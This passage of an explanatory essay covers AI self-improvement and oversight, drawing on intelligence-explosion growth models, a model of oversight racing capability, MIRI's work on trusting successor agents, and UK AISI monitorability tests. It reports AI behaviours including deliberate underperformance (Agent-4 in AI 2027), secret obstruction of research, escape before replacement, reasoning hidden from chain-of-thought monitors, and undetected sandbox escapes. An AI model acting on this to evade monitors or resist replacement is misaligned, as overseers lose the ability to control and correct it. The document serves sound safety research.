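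The doubling time makes a large difference to a company that reviews its safeguards once a year. The horizon grows a little more than threefold between reviews if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. At the four-month rate, a model with a 20-hour horizon at one review would have successors with a 160-hour horizon, or four working weeks, by the next. Reviewing every three months would reduce the growth between reviews to about 1.7 times.

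If an AI's time horizon grows eightfold, overseeing it does not necessarily become eight times harder, and even equal proportional increases in the horizon are not equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

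The longest tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. It later warned that the set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is one reason it needed harder tasks. A model's time horizon also doesn't show which tasks it can do. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

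Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasters have relied far too heavily on these measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the work their own staff give it. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, he finds that horizons estimated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* story are more than 110 times as long as either. He finds that the gap has been growing.

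If Naam is right, AI may take over AI research later than the forecasts suggest, and overseers will have longer between tiers. His comparison is less reassuring about individual safeguards. Everyday work often involves unclear instructions and missing context, which METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks. A safeguard that an AI can probe repeatedly, with a clear result each time, may resemble those tasks more than everyday work.

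A continuous measure also doesn't remove the need to choose a threshold. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. By August 2026, it doubted whether any finite horizon marked that point, and it gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought full coding automation would require, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change brings the forecast forward by a little over six months, about as long as the whole tier lasts in the example above.

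## When would AI capability grow faster than the means of overseeing it?

The timetable in *AI 2027* depends on AI research getting faster as AI does more of it. Overseers would then have less time with each generation, as Vinge expected. But people can also use AI for monitoring and safety research, so oversight could speed up too. Economists' models of research can help compare the two rates, and recent figures from AI companies give some idea of whether AI research has begun to speed up.

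### The feedback loop

Once AI can do AI research, better software also means more researchers, because the same computers can run more copies of the AI. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each improvement.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example of AI improving its own software. An AI system writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two copies on the same hardware. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. Two copies need 3 months to write 6 papers, and four copies need 4.5 months to write 18, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now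 suppose each doubling takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and so on, so in theory infinitely many fit into eight months.

The *returns to research effort*, r, is the number of times the software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. It is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one, with the threshold at 1. Even a loop below the threshold could be a problem for overseers. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

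The most prominent analysis since then is by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They use a standard growth equation from economics, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

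Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. The exponent λ measures the returns to labour, or how much faster progress gets when more researchers work on it. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Dividing λ by β gives r. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality, and the equation becomes

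dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant. Chan and colleagues' central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39. On these figures, doubling the research labour makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, while doubling the quality of the software makes each further percentage gain about twice as hard. A fully automated loop gets both effects at once, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then AI is progressing more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

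The same arithmetic gives infinite progress after 19 months. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model stops working, not as a prediction.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that A in such models often measures how efficiently AI uses computers. In that case the amount of AI labour explodes, and he thinks "labour explosion" would be a more precise name. Overseers would at first face a problem of volume, like the team that can read only one alert in 50. However, Ord regards these models as something of a lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

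### Is r above 1?

The estimate of 1.40 for labour returns (λ) is surprisingly high. Ord notes that economists usually set λ at 1 or below, because researchers working in parallel duplicate work and have to coordinate. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would very slowly decelerate. This does not refute the central estimate, since re-estimating the model with λ fixed at 1 would probably change β as well, but it is a reason to look closely at where the estimate comes from.

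Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Forethought's report cites estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. According to Dong (2026), in a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Chan and colleagues rely on three areas of AI research with central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9. One estimate they cite has a 90 per cent interval from 0.73 to 2.09.

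As an illustration, Li and colleagues chose a probability distribution to match that interval and found a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the model's median time to infinite growth is about 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years. The long waits come from values of r only slightly above 1, where each doubling is barely faster than the last.

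Measurement errors could also bias the estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, criticises the use of paper counts to measure research effort, because these counts miss ideas from other fields and academic work that companies later use. If such contributions were growing faster than the measured effort, r would look higher than it is. Ho and Whitfill find the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and think experiments are the best way to make progress.

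A more basic problem is that past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from having more computing power for experiments. Eth and Davidson first put r at roughly 1 to 4, then lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of hardware. They still thought an explosion fairly likely, because better software reduces the computing power that experiments need, and researchers can learn a lot about large systems from small experiments. For instance, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power.

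Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can substitute for computing power, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. If it substitutes easily, millions of automated researchers could make rapid progress on today's chips. Otherwise, most of them would be waiting for computing time. The two versions of the model that Whitfill and Wu fitted gave different results.

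Hardware would probably not stay fixed, though. *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two further feedback loops, in which AI could improve chip designs and chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several connected sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation calibrated to recent trends, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years.

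An r below 1 for software alone would therefore not rule out an explosion. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, which is what sceptics doubt.

### How much would training time slow the loop?

A new AI system can help with research only after it has been trained, and training the largest models can take months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more capable system.

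Ord calls the time taken to go once round the loop the *generation time*, and proves that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Li and colleagues get a similar result when they add a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. Their model never reaches infinity, however short the delay and however large r.

Growth with a delay can still be extremely fast. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was 10 times as good as at the start would be 100 times as good about six months later, 10,000 times as good after another six, and 100 million times as good after six more. Overseers would always have three months with each generation, but a testing programme that takes three months could stay on schedule and still have to assess a larger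 jump in capability each time.

### A race between capability and oversight

Li and colleagues also model oversight as a second field of research, with its own returns to labour and its own rate at which ideas get harder to find. A fixed share of the AI workforce, θ, works on oversight and the rest works on capability. If S is the quality of oversight, it improves according to

dS/dt = c_S × S^(1 − β_S) × (θkA)^(λ_S)

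where kA is the total AI workforce and the subscript S marks the values for oversight. Dawn Song, one of Chan's co-authors, has given a practical reason to expect AI to do this work. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that people now need AI to monitor what AI agents do, because human ability alone is too limited, as Jeong (2026) reported for the Korean site iNews24.

The oversight workforce in this arrangement grows along with capability, so the scheme is not fixed. The model is therefore relevant to the strong claim, that safeguards will fail even if people keep improving them.

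If λ − β is smaller for oversight than for capability, the ratio of oversight to capability, S/A, tends to zero as the explosion proceeds. If it is larger, the ratio grows without limit. The share of the workforce doing oversight determines the ratio's long-run value only when λ − β is exactly equal for the two fields.

Suppose that oversight research has labour returns of 1.2 and a difficulty growth of 1.0, a difference of 0.2. The difference for capability, on Chan and colleagues' estimates, is 0.39. In the long run, the ratio then varies as

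A^((0.2 − 0.39)/1.0) = A^(−0.19)

If capability rises a thousandfold, oversight becomes about 270 times better, so the ratio of oversight to capability falls to about 27 per cent of its earlier value. If oversight stayed fixed, the ratio would fall a thousandfold. If labour returns to oversight were 1.5 instead of 1.2, the exponent would be +0.11 and the ratio would roughly double for the same rise in capability.

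The workforce share matters much more over a limited period than in the long run. In the example, raising it from 10 to 20 per cent would make the ratio about 2.7 times as high at any given level of capability, once the starting conditions no longer mattered. Capability would have to rise about 190-fold to cancel that gain. A company that needed oversight to hold only up to a particular level of capability might find the larger share well worth paying for. Li and colleagues warn against reading their result as proof that fixed spending on safety is useless.

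They also say that treating S/A as a measure of whether oversight is adequate is a modelling assumption, and it is a large one. A ratio of one quarter might be enough for a safeguard with little headroom, such as an unplugged cable, but far too low for a reviewer who has to detect lies. The direction of the trend can even depend on the units. Oversight that is 270 times better on one scale is about 72,000 times better on a scale that squares every score, and on that scale it has outpaced a thousandfold rise in capability. Nothing in the model determines which scale corresponds to actual safety. Researchers would have to test how often overseers catch systems of different abilities, as Engels and colleagues began to do with their games.

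Li and colleagues want researchers to measure the returns and difficulty of oversight research as well as its budget. Its labour returns may be lower than those of capability research. Ord expects automated research to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, which includes safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's efforts to understand and respond. Having a thousand times as many AI researchers would not make a company's board meetings or court cases go a thousand times faster. If labour returns to oversight were below 0.39 in this model, oversight would stop at a finite level while capability kept growing, because capability would grow too quickly for the extra labour to achieve much.

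However, copies of Claude recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap in weak-to-strong training, which suggests that AI labour can make rapid progress on an oversight problem when a server scores every attempt. The returns to AI labour may therefore differ a lot between safety problems with checkable answers and those without.

### Moving more of the workforce to oversight

Li and colleagues calculate how quickly a company would have to move AI researchers away from capability work to prevent an explosion. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, 47 per cent of the workforce would have to be diverted by the time capability reached ten times today's level, and 85 per cent by the time it reached a thousand times. On this schedule, capability would grow at a steady exponential rate. Diverting a constant share would only postpone the explosion. If that share were half the workforce, for instance,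 the explosion would take about 2.6 times as long to arrive.

Slowing capability in this way does not guarantee that oversight keeps up. Li and colleagues construct a case in which the share of the workforce working on oversight rises towards 100 per cent and capability grows only exponentially, yet the ratio of oversight to capability still tends to zero, halving whenever capability quadruples. This happens because oversight ideas get harder to find so quickly that even nearly the whole workforce cannot keep pace.

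Competition makes the plan even harder, because a company with 85 per cent of its AI researchers working on something other than capability could easily lose its lead to a rival that kept them all on capability.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Any plan to change course once progress accelerates depends on noticing the acceleration early. Li and colleagues ask how long this would take under favourable conditions. A monitor sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the normal rate, and knows exactly how fast the rate would rise in an explosion. It has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. The improvements arrive at random times, and the answer depends heavily on their size:

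| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed for a verdict | Average time until the verdict | Average time left before infinite growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The monitor quickly gets a lot of data when progress comes in small improvements. When progress comes in large jumps, it has only a few intervals to compare, and the explosion is nearly over by the time the pattern is clear. With tenfold jumps, people would have a little over a week left, on average, after the monitor reached its verdict.

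Real monitors do not know the normal rate exactly, and they see product releases and test results rather than every new idea. They may also have evidence not included in the model, such as a company's internal records, so they could do better or worse than these figures.

If the response is slow, waiting for a verdict may be the wrong approach. Suppose each improvement is a doubling and people need a year to put a response in place. To be 95 per cent sure of finishing in time, they would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. Li and colleagues' illustration begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so people who started on the first day would have a 14 per cent chance of being too late. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they are a reason to prepare the response in advance.

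### Is the loop closing?

AI's share of research work has risen quickly. Anthropic reported that its AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues note that by September 2026, AI systems at OpenAI were routinely completing research and development tasks that would take the company's staff days. According to Dong, Google has reported that AI plays a part in almost all of its work on code, technical design and research ideas.

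These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but the models require an estimate of how much faster research goes as a result. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. At 80 per cent it would be 5 times as fast, and at 99 per cent, 100 times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest to automate. Small gains today could therefore be followed by very large ones, but a rapid rise from 1 to 26 per cent does not show that AI will soon do the last few per cent.

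The staff also choose which tasks to hand over, and AI may complete some work that nobody would otherwise have done. OpenAI reported in September that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that this figure measures neither effective research labour nor r, and that OpenAI mentioned growing computing power as another possible cause of its faster research. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is closer to the measurement required for the models, but a single increase does not show whether further AI labour will keep producing increases.

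Chan and colleagues look at the same evidence and consider an explosion far from certain, as Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. They list several things that could prevent one, including limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and long training runs. By Dong's account, they do not think the productivity gains so far have clearly crossed the threshold for explosive growth. They also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by the middle of 2028, automate research projects that take people months.

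One of the co-authors, Anthropic's Jack Clark, had written in May in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably as a demonstration with a system well behind the leading ones. This would show that the loop can run without people, but r could still be below 1. IFP, an American policy think tank, similarly finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but finds that how much acceleration would follow is less well understood.

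CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two interpretations of what AI companies are doing. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described. Others see people using a better tool, much as programmers once moved from machine code to modern programming languages. Both groups can expect AI's share of the work to keep rising, so further increases will not show which of them is right. An experiment of the kind Ho and Whitfill want might be more informative. A company could give several research teams the same computers and very different amounts of AI labour, then compare how much progress each team made.

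## Would an AI build a successor that it could not control?

An AI that builds a smarter successor is in much the same position as its own developers, because it has to hand power to a system whose actions it can't fully predict and whose aims may differ from its own. If AIs recognised this danger and held back, the sequence of generations might slow down without any human safeguard. The models of the feedback loop leave out this possibility, since they rest on the assumption that an AI able to build a better AI will do so.

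In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, so his argument doesn't require AIs to have feelings.

### The case for restraint

Salib starts from three premises that people usually apply to AI built by humans: a highly capable system can have almost any goal, nearly every goal gives it reason to protect itself and gather resources, and aligning it with its maker's aims is hard. If these premises imply that a smarter AI would be dangerous to human builders, they also imply that it would be dangerous to an AI that built it.

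An AI could copy its own goal into its successor, but Salib argues that this would not always prevent conflict, because many goals refer to the AI that holds them. If an AI cares only about the paper clips that it makes itself, a more capable successor with the same goal would compete with it for steel.

An AI may also learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it pursues something that only coincided with the reward during training. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training, there were always more chests than keys. When researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though it needed only half of them.

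An AI rewarded for making paper clips might learn to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same reward, the successor might find that casting clips is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would see this as a disaster. The first AI also couldn't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is scattered over billions of parameters and the AI would first have to work out how to read it.

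The point about goals that refer to their owner is the weaker of the two. A model trained to repair software might come to value working software, whoever does the repairs, and would have no reason to oppose a successor that shared this goal. An AI could also avoid new training by making exact copies of itself. Salib responds that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. That is a real risk, but copies mainly add labour and do not make any one system smarter. Goal misgeneralisation is a more serious problem because it can affect any successor that needs further training.

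### Which ability comes first?

An AI has reason to hold back only if it can see the danger and cannot yet remove it. Salib therefore considers the order in which AIs will acquire the abilities to recognise the risk, to improve AI and to align the improved system:

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
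| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself at first, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks that by far the most likely order is that AIs will recognise the risk of improving themselves, then become able to do it, and only later solve alignment, because they will probably solve easier problems before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI mostly needs to understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways. To improve itself on purpose, it needs that understanding and expert knowledge of AI research. Alignment looks harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI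 than to build a capable AI with the right aims. The same pattern holds among people, most of whom can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, while few can advance the technology and nobody has solved alignment.

Salib therefore expects progress to level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first. This prediction contradicts most takeoff forecasts.

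Salib also argues that the more dangerous orders are less alarming than they look. If AIs usually learned to align systems before they learned to improve them, alignment would have to be the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. The argument holds only if each problem is about as hard for AIs as it is for people. If AIs had a special advantage in aligning their successors, they could solve alignment before people did.

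AI development since 2024 doesn't look much like a plateau. GPT-4 could already explain the risk argument, including how it applies to AIs that build other AIs, and later models have done a growing share of the research at AI companies. This shows that an AI can understand the argument for restraint and still help to build its successors. It does not refute Salib, because the companies still decide what to build and the models may have no lasting goals to protect.

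### Trusting a system that you cannot predict

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had studied a mathematical version of this problem about a decade earlier. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they could not do the same for the general, whose value lies in strategies that nobody else has thought of.

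A parent AI has the same difficulty with a smarter successor. If it could work out what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle*, after Vernor Vinge. The parent therefore has to rely on more general facts about the successor, such as how it reasons. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this kind of thinking *Vingean reflection*.

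*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones in turn. The agents are called "tiling" because this pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an extremely cautious agent. It has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The component can suggest another action, but must supply a proof that the suggestion is at least as good as the default. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action.

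Suppose the component suggests building a successor that works the same way but has a much cleverer component. The parent cannot predict what the successor will do, but it knows the successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof. The parent would therefore only need to establish that whatever the successor proves is true.

The parent cannot do this if both agents use the same mathematical theory, T. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, says that if T is able to prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", T already proves φ, where φ is any statement. One way to show this uses Gödel's result that no consistent theory of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency:

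1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory can then prove that T does not prove φ.
3. If the enlarged theory contained a contradiction, that contradiction would amount to a proof of φ in T. By proving that T has no such proof, the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. So T already proves φ.

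The parent can therefore vouch for a particular conclusion of the successor only if T also proves that conclusion directly. It cannot trust the successor's proofs in general without seeing them. If its designers try to fix this by adding an axiom that everything T proves is true, where T includes the new axiom, the theory becomes inconsistent. It can then prove anything, including that a disastrous action is better than doing nothing.

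The simplest solution uses a sequence of theories. T₀ is the standard set of axioms for mathematics, T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but each successor has to use a weaker theory than its parent. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

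"Weaker" here refers only to what the theory can prove. A successor that uses T₆ could still think faster and have much better ideas. Designers could also start higher up the ladder. An agent that started at T₁₀₀₀ and built a new generation every six months would take 500 years to reach the bottom. But in this model, an agent that leaves its code unchanged is also choosing a successor, itself at the next moment, so each decision takes it down a level. At one decision a second, it would reach the bottom in under 17 minutes.

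### Proposed ways round the obstacle

A less strict agent can make the opposite mistake. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then next time it will either press it or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed later. Since the button gets pressed either way, it concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button. This *procrastination paradox* results from trusting one's future self too much. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the same dilemma, in which the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

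Fallenstein avoided running out of theories by using an infinite sequence in which each theory trusts the next. This allows any number of rewrites, but the trust covers only claims that something checkable holds at every moment, such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can put some goals into this form if it values later rewards less and has a computable model of its environment. The agent must still find a formal proof before it departs from its default. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* says the known solutions deal with both the Löb problem and the procrastination paradox, but calls them "by no means satisfactory".

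Another approach is to reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Some difficulty remains, since Fallenstein had found the procrastination paradox in an earlier probabilistic system.

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, meaning that they take the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. They prove that an agent that chooses its whole plan at once has no reason to modify itself if its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. But such an agent makes every future decision at the start, so it never has to trust a decision it could not predict.

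Their more realistic result covers an agent that makes each decision as it arises and knows only the rule it will use later. The proof assumes that a self-modification changes exactly one response. It also requires the agent to judge how good a future decision will be before knowing what the decision is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. This is hard even for an agent judging itself, and a smarter successor would be harder to judge.

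They hope to improve on this with *logical induction*, a framework that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet settled, and revises them as it gets more computing time. Ordinary probability theory requires beliefs that no bookmaker could exploit with a set of bets that is certain to win. This is too strict for a reasoner with limited computing time, because the bookmaker might have worked out more mathematics than the reasoner has. Logical induction therefore requires only that the beliefs are not easy to exploit.

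The framework handles some kinds of reasoning about oneself, but it does not yet explain how an agent can trust its successors. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so what it would have committed to at the start may be arbitrary. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto found a way to combine the two approaches, but their work did not produce a theorem about trust. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions will produce one, though they expect it to remain "woefully unrealistic".

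This research shows that trusting a smarter mind is hard even for an ideal reasoner. It is much weaker evidence that real AIs will refuse to build successors, because few will insist on proof. MIRI itself thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. An AI might build a successor that it thought had a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals. These small risks would still add up over many generations, as they do for human overseers.

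### Would restraint slow the sequence?

AIs would not hold off building successors for long if they soon solved alignment for themselves. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned Agent-4 solves it when designing Agent-5. Agent-4 deliberately underperforms to gain time for this work, though it cannot underperform by much. In the 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, host Daniel Filan asked why alignment should be easy for an AI when it is so hard for people. Lifland accepted that the difficulty for AIs is probably related to the difficulty for people.

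Lifland argued mainly from effort, guessing that Agent-4 puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into aligning its successor as people could, after adjusting for quality. An AI might also have an easier task, because it only has to pass on goals that training has already produced, while people are trying to produce different ones. He also mentioned the argument that an AI could change itself gradually and check at each step that its goals had stayed the same. Filan doubted that this would fit current practice, since he assumed developers usually start a larger network from scratch.

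Extra effort would help an AI align its successor only if effort can solve the problem, and nobody knows whether it can. If it can, that is bad for human overseers, because a misaligned AI that could align its successors would no longer have a reason to delay building them. Each new generation would then inherit its aims.

An AI may also not care what happens after its successor takes over. Salib's argument assumes that it does. The argument does not require the AI to value survival for its own sake, and an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that fully shared its goals. But an AI whose only goal is to finish today's programming task has no reason to refuse if that task is to write training code for the next model.

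Rivals make restraint harder even for AIs that do care, because if one AI holds back, another may go ahead. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than people, because there might be only a few of them at first and they could show one another their code. But the case for restraint depends on AIs being unable to read learned goals. If they cannot read their own, they will probably have trouble reading a rival's, and Salib concedes in a note that making the code comprehensible may be a hard problem. Lifland thought misaligned AIs from different companies could probably cooperate, but was unsure because it would depend on how similar their goals were.

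Filan raised another way the prospect of successors might restrain an AI. He described an argument, which he attributed to Guive Assadi, that AIs will respect people's property because they expect to become obsolete themselves one day, and helping to dispossess their predecessors would set a precedent for their own dispossession. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so AIs would not always expect better ones to follow. In a fast takeoff, a single decision might also settle who controls the future, leaving little time for precedents to matter.

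The largest problem for the argument is that AIs may have no say, because developers can train a more capable model whether or not the current one approves. Salib acknowledges this and suggests that AIs might secretly obstruct human research to prevent it. That could slow the development of successors, but it would itself be a failure of oversight, since people would already have lost control of what their systems were doing.

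An AI that could not stop its developers from training a replacement might still have a reason to help them. Suppose it estimates that the replacement has a 5 per cent chance of sharing its goals, and that helping would raise the chance to 20 per cent. It would then have a reason to help, even though the replacement would probably still not share its goals. If it saw no way to influence the replacement, it might instead try to escape before the replacement arrived. Lifland considered this perhaps the strongest reason for a misaligned AI to attempt an escape.

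## What have recent model generations shown about oversight?

Today's models cannot veto their successors, so control depends on how well people can watch each generation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, studies this as *monitorability*. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

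The monitor is usually another AI that reads an AI agent's actions, the text in which the agent works through its task (its *chain of thought*), or both. The chain of thought is useful because an agent that writes out a plan to do something forbidden leaves a record of the plan before it acts.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this kind of oversight might weaken. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Because the forecast came first, the result is harder to dismiss as a pattern picked out afterwards.

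### What a monitor can still see

A monitor can read a model's reasoning only if the model has to write it down. AISI had models solve mathematics problems without showing any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

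Both times are estimates, and a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics this way may not be able to plan a deception that would take as long. But the increase is nearly sevenfold, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought will miss any plan short enough for the model to make without writing it there.

AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test measured how well models can do this when told to, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

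Both changes seem to follow from ordinary progress in AI. OpenAI researchers examined their causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and that some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Training by reward, and training on text written by other models, can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale.

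Developers make most of these changes to improve their models, so they will be reluctant to give them up. A fixed monitor that depends on the chain of thought should therefore catch less with each generation, even if no model tries to evade it. This supports the weak claim, that some fixed schemes fail as AI improves.

A monitor can also ignore the reasoning and watch only what the model does. AISI tested this by asking models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. But the newest model in the test, from a developer that AISI did not name, did so in 32 per cent.

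The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it tried in all the others, about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it overstates how often this model would escape if asked to. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

This is about the closest recent evidence comes to testing a fixed scheme against successive generations, and the scheme did worse against the stronger ones. But the result comes from the weakest sandbox. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, so a sandbox with no simple way out might have held up much better. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by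 itself.

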